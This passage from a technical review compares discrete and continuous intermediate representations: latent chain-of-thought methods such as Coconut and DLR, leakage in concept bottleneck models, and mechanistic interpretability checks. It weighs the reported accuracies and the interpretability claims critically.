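Sparsity without discreteness gave about two-thirds of the discrete agent's lead over the continuous agent in the first world and about a third in the second. The agents kept learning after each change, so these rewards mostly measure how fast they adapted. The encoders give more direct evidence of generalisation, since the VQ-VAE's reconstruction error rose much less than the others' when the layout changed. The discrete encoder was slower to learn at first, and agents that started training alongside it did worse than those with continuous representations. Grid worlds also suit discrete codes unusually well, because their objects and positions are already discrete.

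## Discrete and continuous reasoning steps in language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning already passes discrete values from one step to the next, because every token (a word or part of a word) comes from a fixed vocabulary. This chain of thought is easy to read, but many of its tokens only make the text fluent. Researchers have tried to shorten it by replacing the written steps with continuous vectors or with codes from a learned vocabulary.

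Suppose James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in a week. A language model using chain of thought writes "3 × 3 = 9" and then "9 × 60 = 540". For each token, the model's last layer computes a vector h, the model picks the token that scores highest against h, and that token's stored vector becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that feeds h itself back as the next input for a set number of steps instead of choosing a token. The model then answers in words.

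With a learned vocabulary, the model again chooses discrete tokens, but each one stands for a longer stretch of reasoning than an ordinary token. In an example from *Token Assorted* (2025), two codes replace the first 32 tokens of a written chain of reasoning, and the rest stays in words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) treats a whole sequence of reserved tokens as a discrete latent variable. Summing over all possible sequences is intractable, so the method uses written reasoning to guide early training.

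In their usual form, none of these formats is a strict bottleneck, because the model can also attend to the question and to the hidden vectors at earlier positions. It can therefore derive its answer from those, regardless of what it passes on as the next input.

### What the continuous vectors contribute

Coconut's training begins with written solutions. It replaces the first step with vectors, then the first two, and so on. The loss covers only the remaining text, so nothing specifies what a vector should contain. Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on ProsQA, where the model must decide which of two invented categories someone belongs to, using premises like "Every wug is a blicket". The table shows percentage accuracy with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

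| Reasoning before the answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| None | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without gradual replacement | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual replacement with pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result as a breadth-first search, in which one vector can represent several possible next steps, while a written chain follows only one. However, pause tokens do almost as well, even though they are identical fillers that carry nothing from one step to the next. Coconut's lead over chain of thought on ProsQA therefore comes mostly from the gradual training. On GSM8K, the vectors add ten points over pause tokens, but chain of thought is still better.

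### Codes learned from written reasoning

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* presents Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) as the first discrete framework of this kind, although *Token Assorted* had used learned codes the year before. DLR renders a written solution as an image. An encoder designed for reading documents compresses the image into at most 256 vectors, and vector quantisation replaces each vector with one of 10,000 codebook entries. A decoder learns to recover the text from these entries. This part of training uses about a million written solutions.

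The language model then learns to use the codes in three stages. First, training updates only the layers that connect the codes to the model. Next, the model learns to produce the right codes for each question, followed by the answer. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and correct formatting. It also rewards the model when a second language model can answer the question given the decoded codes. But the second model sees the question too, so it may succeed even when the decoded text is useless.

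These are percentage accuracies with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. CODI trains its vectors to match hidden states from written reasoning, and CoLaR compresses groups of written tokens into vectors.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith | Average | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 83.1 | 52.3 | 82.9 | 98.5 | 79.2 | 105.1 |
| No reasoning | 27.4 | 9.2 | 69.4 | 86.3 | 48.1 | 0 |
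| Coconut | 16.9 | 5.4 | 43.6 | 60.3 | 31.6 | 6.0 |
| CODI | 7.3 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 18.3 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| CoLaR | 40.0 | 9.2 | 57.7 | 82.2 | 47.3 | 31.8 |
| DLR before reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 13.7 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 56.9 | 5.3 |
| DLR | 62.2 | 19.3 | 72.3 | 97.8 | 62.9 | 5.4 |

DLR scores far higher than the continuous methods. It uses about a twentieth as many tokens as chain of thought, but its average accuracy is 16 points lower. The continuous scores, which come from earlier papers, are suspiciously low. All three continuous methods average less than the model does with no reasoning. Coconut scored twice as high on GSM8K with GPT-2, which is about thirty times smaller than the model used here. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) replicated CODI with GPT-2 and reached 41.8%, compared with 7.3% here.

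RoT is a closer continuous counterpart to DLR, because it also learns from images of written reasoning. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a related model that accepts images, RoT averaged 55.4% with 32 vectors, while DLR averaged 57.3% with about five codes before reinforcement learning. When DLR used the model's own image encoder instead of the document encoder, it needed about 31 codes and averaged 54.2%. Discrete codes were therefore no more accurate than continuous vectors at roughly equal length. DLR's advantages were a much shorter sequence when it used the document encoder, and codes that reinforcement learning could improve further.

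The methods also differ in supervision. DLR's codes come from written solutions, so the model has a correct code to learn at every position. Coconut uses written solutions only to schedule its training, and CODI uses them only to produce hidden states for the model to match. DLR's codebook was also trained on over 600,000 solutions from outside the GSM8K training data.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* calls GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith out-of-domain tests, but none of them is designed to require more steps than the training problems. SVAMP varies the wording and structure of existing problems. Its written solutions average 54 tokens and MultiArith's 58, compared with 120 for GSM8K, and a model that doesn't reason already does well on both. GSM-Hard uses GSM8K problems with larger numbers. Chain of thought keeps 63% of its GSM8K accuracy on GSM-Hard, while DLR, which uses discrete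 codes, keeps 31% and Coconut, which is continuous, keeps 32%. The similar results for DLR and Coconut don't support the paper's claim that discrete codes prevent the drift that affects continuous methods.

### Longer searches

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, did test problems with more steps. Their task, ProsQA-Ext, lists premises of the form "A is B" in random order and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting category. The 400,000 training problems need 3 to 6 hops from one category to the next, and the out-of-distribution problems need 7 to 12. They trained five versions of a four-layer Transformer from scratch:

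- One answers directly.
- One writes out the shortest proof first.
- One processes six pause tokens first.
- One feeds back six continuous vectors, as Coconut does, and can still consult the question when it answers.
- One feeds back six vectors and has to answer from those vectors alone.

The two continuous versions were trained without written reasoning. Both were nearly perfect on problems with 3 to 6 hops. The pause-token version was close behind, and chain of thought also did well. On the longer problems, the continuous version that answers from its vectors alone did best, narrowly ahead of the other continuous version. Pause tokens and direct answers did clearly worse, and chain of thought did worst.

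Cheng and Zhang attribute the failures to shortcuts. In the training problems, the correct candidate tends to have fewer premises leading to it than the wrong one. When they moved premises to reverse this cue without changing the answer, the direct and pause-token versions lost much of their accuracy, while the continuous versions were much less affected. Chain of thought relied on a different cue. Its first step tended to go to categories with few premises leading in and many leading out.

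The continuous version that answers from its vectors alone appears to have learned a search. Cheng and Zhang swapped two links in a problem so that the other candidate became correct, then copied one vector from the altered problem into a run on the original. Copying an early vector could change the answer when the swap was near the start of the path, but only later vectors could when it was further along. On 8-hop problems with a swap at depth 4, copying the right vector made the model give the altered problem's answer about 70 percentage points more often. This fits a search in which each vector stores the categories reached so far. Six vectors were enough for 12 hops, so the search does not strictly advance one hop per vector.

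They also found that eight of the model's 20 attention heads and feedforward layers performed most of this computation. With only those eight active in the recurrent steps, the model gave its usual answer on 90.9% of the longer problems, compared with 55.8% for eight chosen at random.

However, the longer problems differ from the training problems in more than depth. Each contains two separate chains of equal length, one leading to each candidate, and all extra premises lead to side branches. Exactly one premise leads to each candidate, so the direct and pause-token versions can't use their usual cue. They might have failed on such graphs at 6 hops too. The shortcut explains chain of thought's failure less well. Categories on the correct path also have only one premise leading in, so the chain-of-thought version's preference should often favour the correct step. Its greater difficulty may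 have been writing a proof longer than any in training.

### Deeper formulas

He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, studied nesting instead of search. Small GPT-2-type models learned to evaluate formulas with up to five AND, OR and NOT operations without intermediate steps. On formulas with ten operations, they scored 80% at nesting depth 4, 62% at depth 5, 54% at depth 6 and 51% at depth 7. Guessing would score 50%.

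Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with the number of operations. The −0.21 correlation understates the effect of adding operations, because accuracy at depth 4 fell from 100% with five operations to 70% with seven, then fluctuated instead of falling further.

According to the paper, each layer can resolve only one level of nesting. In the examples shown, the correct value did emerge in later layers for deeper formulas. But eight-layer models scored at most one point higher than four-layer models, so a shortage of layers cannot be the whole problem.

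A loop similar to that of Petruzzellis and colleagues used one network to find solvable parts and another to replace them with their values. It raised accuracy at depth 12 from 51.8% to 66.7%. Without separate networks for these two tasks, the loop's accuracy fell to zero by depth 8. Passing on symbols was therefore not enough by itself, as Kim and No also found on ListOps.

### Why the rankings differ

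Chain of thought beats every latent method on average in the DLR comparison but comes last in Cheng and Zhang's. The tasks have different requirements, as a search benefits from keeping several paths open, while a maths problem usually needs a few exact numbers in the right order.

Whether a model keeps several paths open in one vector depends on its training. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the vectors from Coconut models on ProsQA. Accuracy fell by at most one point in models that had started from a pretrained language model. In a two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task, whose vectors gave substantial probability to several possible next steps, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two wide layers reached 96.0% accuracy and one with twelve narrow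 layers reached 72.4%, as one would expect if a vector needs width to hold several options.

Pretraining seems to work against this kind of search, because predicting the next word teaches a model to commit to one word. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave QwQ-32B, a much larger model, weighted blends of word vectors, its internal states were almost the same as with the highest-weighted word alone, but most of these blends were already close to a single word. Cheng and Zhang's models had no pretraining, which may be why they learned to search without written examples, while Coconut's GPT-2 did not.

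The chain-of-thought model was also at a disadvantage because it learned from shortest proofs. These contain no exploration, so it had to identify the premise that led to the goal before writing it down. If each choice had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the model would complete 74% of 6-hop proofs and 54% of 12-hop proofs. A fairer comparison would let it carry out a breadth-first search in words by writing down every category reached after each hop.

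Unlike these studies, Altabaa and colleagues compared discrete and continuous steps under the same supervision on problems that need more steps than those in training. In their repeated Transformer block, discrete states were more accurate than continuous ones, and both handled longer problems than chain of thought did.

### Reading the steps

A reader can check a written chain of reasoning directly. On ProsQA, chain-of-thought models often invented premises, which a reader could spot by comparing the proof with the question.

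Continuous vectors have to be translated into words before people can read them. A common method is to score every word in the vocabulary against a vector, as if the model were about to write a word, and read the words with the highest scores. Hao and colleagues found that the top words for the first vector were often intermediate results of the calculation. But Aswal and colleagues found such results more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, even though the pause-token model was 15 points less accurate on GSM8K and its pause tokens pass nothing on. They also measured accuracy after removing the vectors or pause tokens at test time.

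| Model | ProsQA | Steps removed | GSM8K | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, training stages partly mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut needs its vectors for arithmetic but not for ProsQA, the task on which researchers had interpreted them as a search. Mixing the training stages produced a model that did better on arithmetic without its vectors.

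DLR's decoder produces whole sentences, but they can be wrong even when the model's answer is right. In one published example from GSM-Hard, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and bears 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it takes to make a profit. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.50 and the result by 12, yet the model correctly answers 1. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* attributes the wrong numbers to decoder noise, but the decoded steps do not lead to the answer.

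The decoder learns to reproduce written solutions from the codes, so it can produce plausible reasoning even if the codes don't affect the model's answers. Stopping DLR after four codes lowered its average accuracy by 12.4 points, but this could mean either that the model needs the missing codes or that the interruption disrupts it. The swap test from the first section doesn't interrupt the model. Using that test, Wei and colleagues found that the answers of DLR-SFT, apparently a fine-tuned version of DLR, hardly depended on its codes.

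## Whether discrete parts are easier to inspect

DLR's codes get their meanings during training, whereas in a *concept bottleneck model* people choose the meanings in advance. A network called the concept predictor takes, say, a photograph of a bird and estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings", is present. A second network, the label predictor, names the species from these probabilities alone. The training photographs are labelled with both concepts and species.

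The label predictor receives a probability for each concept in a *soft* model, but only a 0 or a 1 in a *hard* model. The two can be alike in most other ways, so comparing them shows fairly directly how discreteness affects interpretability.

### Measuring the four properties

A named concept can be harder to read than it looks, because its value may also contain other information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested for this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by trying to predict each concept from the values of the others. If the concepts are independent and each value contains only information about its own concept, these predictions should be no better than chance.

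Researchers check whether the values are correct by comparing them with labels. If a model learned its concepts without labels, researchers first have to match the learned concepts to the real ones. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that this matching can be exact if each learned concept corresponds to a single real one, but can be arbitrarily difficult if the learned concepts are mixtures of real ones.

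To test faithfulness, researchers replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, a few at a time, and record how often the final answer is right. If the model uses its concepts as intended, accuracy should rise.

Checking repeatability requires training the model a second time. Because the concepts have fixed names, researchers can compare which ones matter most for each label in the two runs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes this comparison for bird models with 22 concepts. On average, two runs shared 4.45 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species, compared with about 1.1 for two random sets of five.

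### How soft concepts leak

Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so a classifier cannot distinguish them by the presence of these features alone. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains how a soft model, which uses predicted probabilities, can still do so, an effect researchers call *leakage*. Suppose the concept predictor gives cats 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail, and gives dogs 0.91 for fur and 0.93 for tail. All four predictions are correct, but the label predictor can identify the species from which probability is higher.

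Leakage can also make a correct intervention produce a wrong answer. If someone confirms that the dog has fur and sets the fur value to 1, that value becomes the larger one and the model answers "cat".

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft ones and H the remaining uncertainty about the label. If cats and dogs are equally common, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty and the soft ones leave none, so the leakage is one bit.

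A model can leak information even if nothing in its training rewards leaking. Mahinpei and colleagues removed all 4s and 5s from a set of MNIST digits and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. They first trained the concept predictor without labels for which digits were odd. Then they trained a label predictor to tell odd from even using the two concept probabilities. Both concepts are false for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities depend on how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, so they carry some information about its general shape.

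In another experiment, each concept was a random dividing line, and its value was the side of the line an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using images of 0, 1, 6 and 7. The figures are percentage accuracies, and guessing would give 50%.

| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

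Soft concepts always did better, but a hundred hard ones also carried far more information than meaningless concepts should. This may be partly because the researchers gave every pixel a positive weight when drawing the lines. Most lines therefore probably sort the images by how much ink they contain, and a 0 or a 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or a 7. Hard concepts still clearly reduce leakage, but they don't rule it out. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that hard models can leak through irrelevant concepts.

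Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data in which the label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave the model concepts for only two of them. When those two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so the best possible accuracy from the two concepts alone is 75%. A soft model exceeded 90% when its two parts were trained together with little weight on getting the concepts right.

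Each of the two concept values carried information about the missing third concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC is the probability that an example with a concept scores higher than an example without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably learn that concept.

### The price of hard concepts

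Hard models are usually less accurate than soft ones, partly because soft models use information they were not supposed to use. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a case in which this information accounts for nearly all of the difference. On artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the labels, the soft model had high accuracy, while the hard model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

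Havasi and colleagues give two reasons for the hard models' lower accuracy. The list of concepts may leave out something the label depends on, and the concept predictor treats concepts as independent even when they exclude one another. If the predictor is unsure whether an animal has fur or scales and gives each a 50% probability, it implies a 25% chance that the animal has both. A soft model can learn to compensate for this during training, but a hard one cannot.

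They therefore changed the hard model to predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. They also added a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no concepts that the model learns for itself using REINFORCE. They report that the revised models predict about as well as soft ones and have much more accurate concepts and interventions.

The extra concepts are as discrete as the named ones, but nobody knows in advance what they mean. A person can leave them out of a prediction, or use a completeness score to see how much the model needs them:

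C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This score is the information that the named concepts c contain about the label, as a share of what the concepts and the image x contain together. A score of 0.6 would mean that 40% of that information is missing from the named concepts. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Havasi and colleagues report that interventions still worked with their side channel, but the objection about interpretability applies as long as the extra concepts have no names.

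### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model has to get information from elsewhere. He thinks this extra information does no harm if it stays separate from the part of the model that an intervention changes.

He tested this on bird photographs, using only 22 of the available concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed, unlabelled features. He trained it with an added loss that penalises wrong answers when all 22 concepts are set to their true values, which teaches the label predictor to rely on the concepts. For comparison, he trained a standard model's label predictor only on the concepts' true values, which keeps leakage very low.

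| | Standard model | With 500 extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct, % | 47.6 | 73.3 |
| AUC of the concepts, % | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Top five concepts shared with a standard model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The model with extra features also responded well to interventions, so leakage doesn't have to prevent people from correcting a model. Without the additional loss, however, the overlap in the last row fell to 2.01 and corrections hardly improved the answers.

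The evidence that the model is just as interpretable is weaker. Its lead of 26 points means that it is right and the standard model wrong on at least a quarter of all the photographs, and the concepts alone are unlikely to explain many of those answers. The overlap in the top five weights isn't conclusive either, because 500 features with small weights can together outweigh five concepts with large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, it can't fully explain the predictions of a model without leakage either. But if that model's answer depends only on the listed concepts, they explain it completely, even when it is wrong.

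He also mentions earlier evidence that leakage can severely damage interventions when the test data differ from the training data. He considers this concern legitimate and doesn't try to refute it. It may be the most important concern for the claim that discrete models are better on unfamiliar inputs.

All these measurements are substitutes for tests with people. In the intervention tests, the corrections come from the dataset's labels, so they are always right, whereas a person might misjudge a wing colour or not know which concept to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies to support his assumption that losing accuracy is highly undesirable even if interpretability improves, but his own experiments don't involve users. In a direct test, one group would use a hard model and another a soft model trained on the same data. Each group would try to predict its model's answers on new images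 and correct the model's mistakes.

### Readable states between unreadable steps

The repeated Transformer block of Altabaa and colleagues has a slot for each variable's value. After every pass, a person can see which variables the model has computed and whether their values are right. The slots do not show how the model computed those values, so Altabaa and colleagues had to analyse a single pass with the same methods researchers use on continuous networks. They changed parts of the input and measured the effect on the network's internal activity.

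They studied a two-layer version on equations that add three variables. Suppose the variables have the values 20, 2 and 6. The sum is 28, which becomes 5 modulo 23. The network computes this in three stages:

- Attention in the first layer copies the names of the three variables to the position of the result.
- Attention in the second layer uses the names to find where the model computed each variable, and copies the values. This is a form of *induction head*, an attention pattern that looks up an earlier occurrence of an item and copies information from there.
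- The feedforward network adds the three values modulo 23.

The addition was the hardest part to explain. Altabaa and colleagues ran through all values from 0 to 22 for the three variables, which gives 12,167 combinations, and broke the network's responses down into waves of different frequencies. They found terms of the form

cos(2πa(x + y + z)/23)

where x, y and z are the three values and a is a whole number. Such a term has the same value for a sum of 28 as for a sum of 5, so the network gets the remainder without having to subtract 23.

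The discrete states made this analysis easier. They divided a long computation into identical passes, so explaining one pass explains the others, and they gave a finite list of inputs to try. But the values within each pass are continuous, and explaining the pass required ordinary reverse engineering.

### Reading continuous networks

Nanda and colleagues had already found a similar method of addition in a Transformer without discrete states between steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, describe how that network adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. It represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies and combines them into sines and cosines of a + b. For every possible answer c, it then adds up five terms

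cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

and chooses the c with the largest total. For the right answer, all five cosines are 1. People can therefore understand a continuous network in this much detail, at least when it is small and has a single, well-defined task.

Researchers often use *sparse autoencoders* to find readable parts in large language models. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions and describes each hidden vector as a combination of a few, each with a real-valued strength. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. Espinosa Zarlenga cites work in which strengthening or weakening such directions changed a model's behaviour in targeted ways, so the directions can be readable and also pass a test by intervention.

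In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman fine-tuned Transformers so that each hidden state was the sum of a few codebook entries, each either present or absent. They report only a modest loss in performance, and they could steer a language model towards a topic by switching on the matching entries. The hidden states were sparse as well as discrete, so the result doesn't show that discreteness made them easier to interpret.

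In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restrict a Transformer so that they can convert the trained network into a program that people can read. They report accuracy similar to that of standard Transformers of comparable size on the fairly small tasks they tried. Unlike the slots in Altabaa and colleagues' model, a program also describes what happens within a step.

### Testing an explanation

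An explanation of a continuous network is a simplified description that can be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues propose two kinds of test. One compares the network's internal state after each component with the state the description predicts. The other replaces part of the network with the description and checks whether the answer changes. They apply both tests to single components and also to everything up to a given point, because small errors can build up from one component to the next.

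The tests measure how often two states are equal. Two real-valued vectors almost never match exactly, so the researchers need a rule for converting continuous states into discrete ones, and the result can depend heavily on this rule. For the middle component of the addition network, the description matched perfectly when they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. They acknowledge that ignoring differences with no later effect makes the test less able to detect errors in the internal description.

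They also analysed a new network, which decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten conditions, such as "x₀ or not x₂", on up to five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to set the variables true or false. The network answered correctly 99.76% of the time. Its first half collects the parts of each condition. In its second half, 34 neurons respond when particular assignments make the formula true, and the network answers "yes" if any one of them responds strongly.

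Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. The simpler one lists the assignments that switch each neuron on. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that an assignment makes a neuron less active. The error rates are upper limits from a 95% confidence interval.

| Description | Wrong about the neurons, % | Wrong about the answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| List of assignments | 30.9 | 0.3 |
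| Decision trees | 18.2 | 1.3 |

The simpler description predicts the answers better but is wrong more often about what happens inside the network, so checking only the answers would favour the less faithful description. One active neuron is enough for a "yes", so mistakes about the others often don't change the predicted answer.

Both descriptions treat a neuron as either on or off, which leaves out how strongly it responds. When the researchers put the descriptions back into the network, they had to set the active neurons to a high value. Otherwise, up to a quarter of the answers changed.

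If a network's states are discrete by design, researchers don't have to choose such thresholds. If there are also few states, as in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's graph networks, researchers can check every case, so they don't need to estimate an error rate. The messages in Liu and colleagues' work are also discrete, but there are far too many possible messages to check them all.
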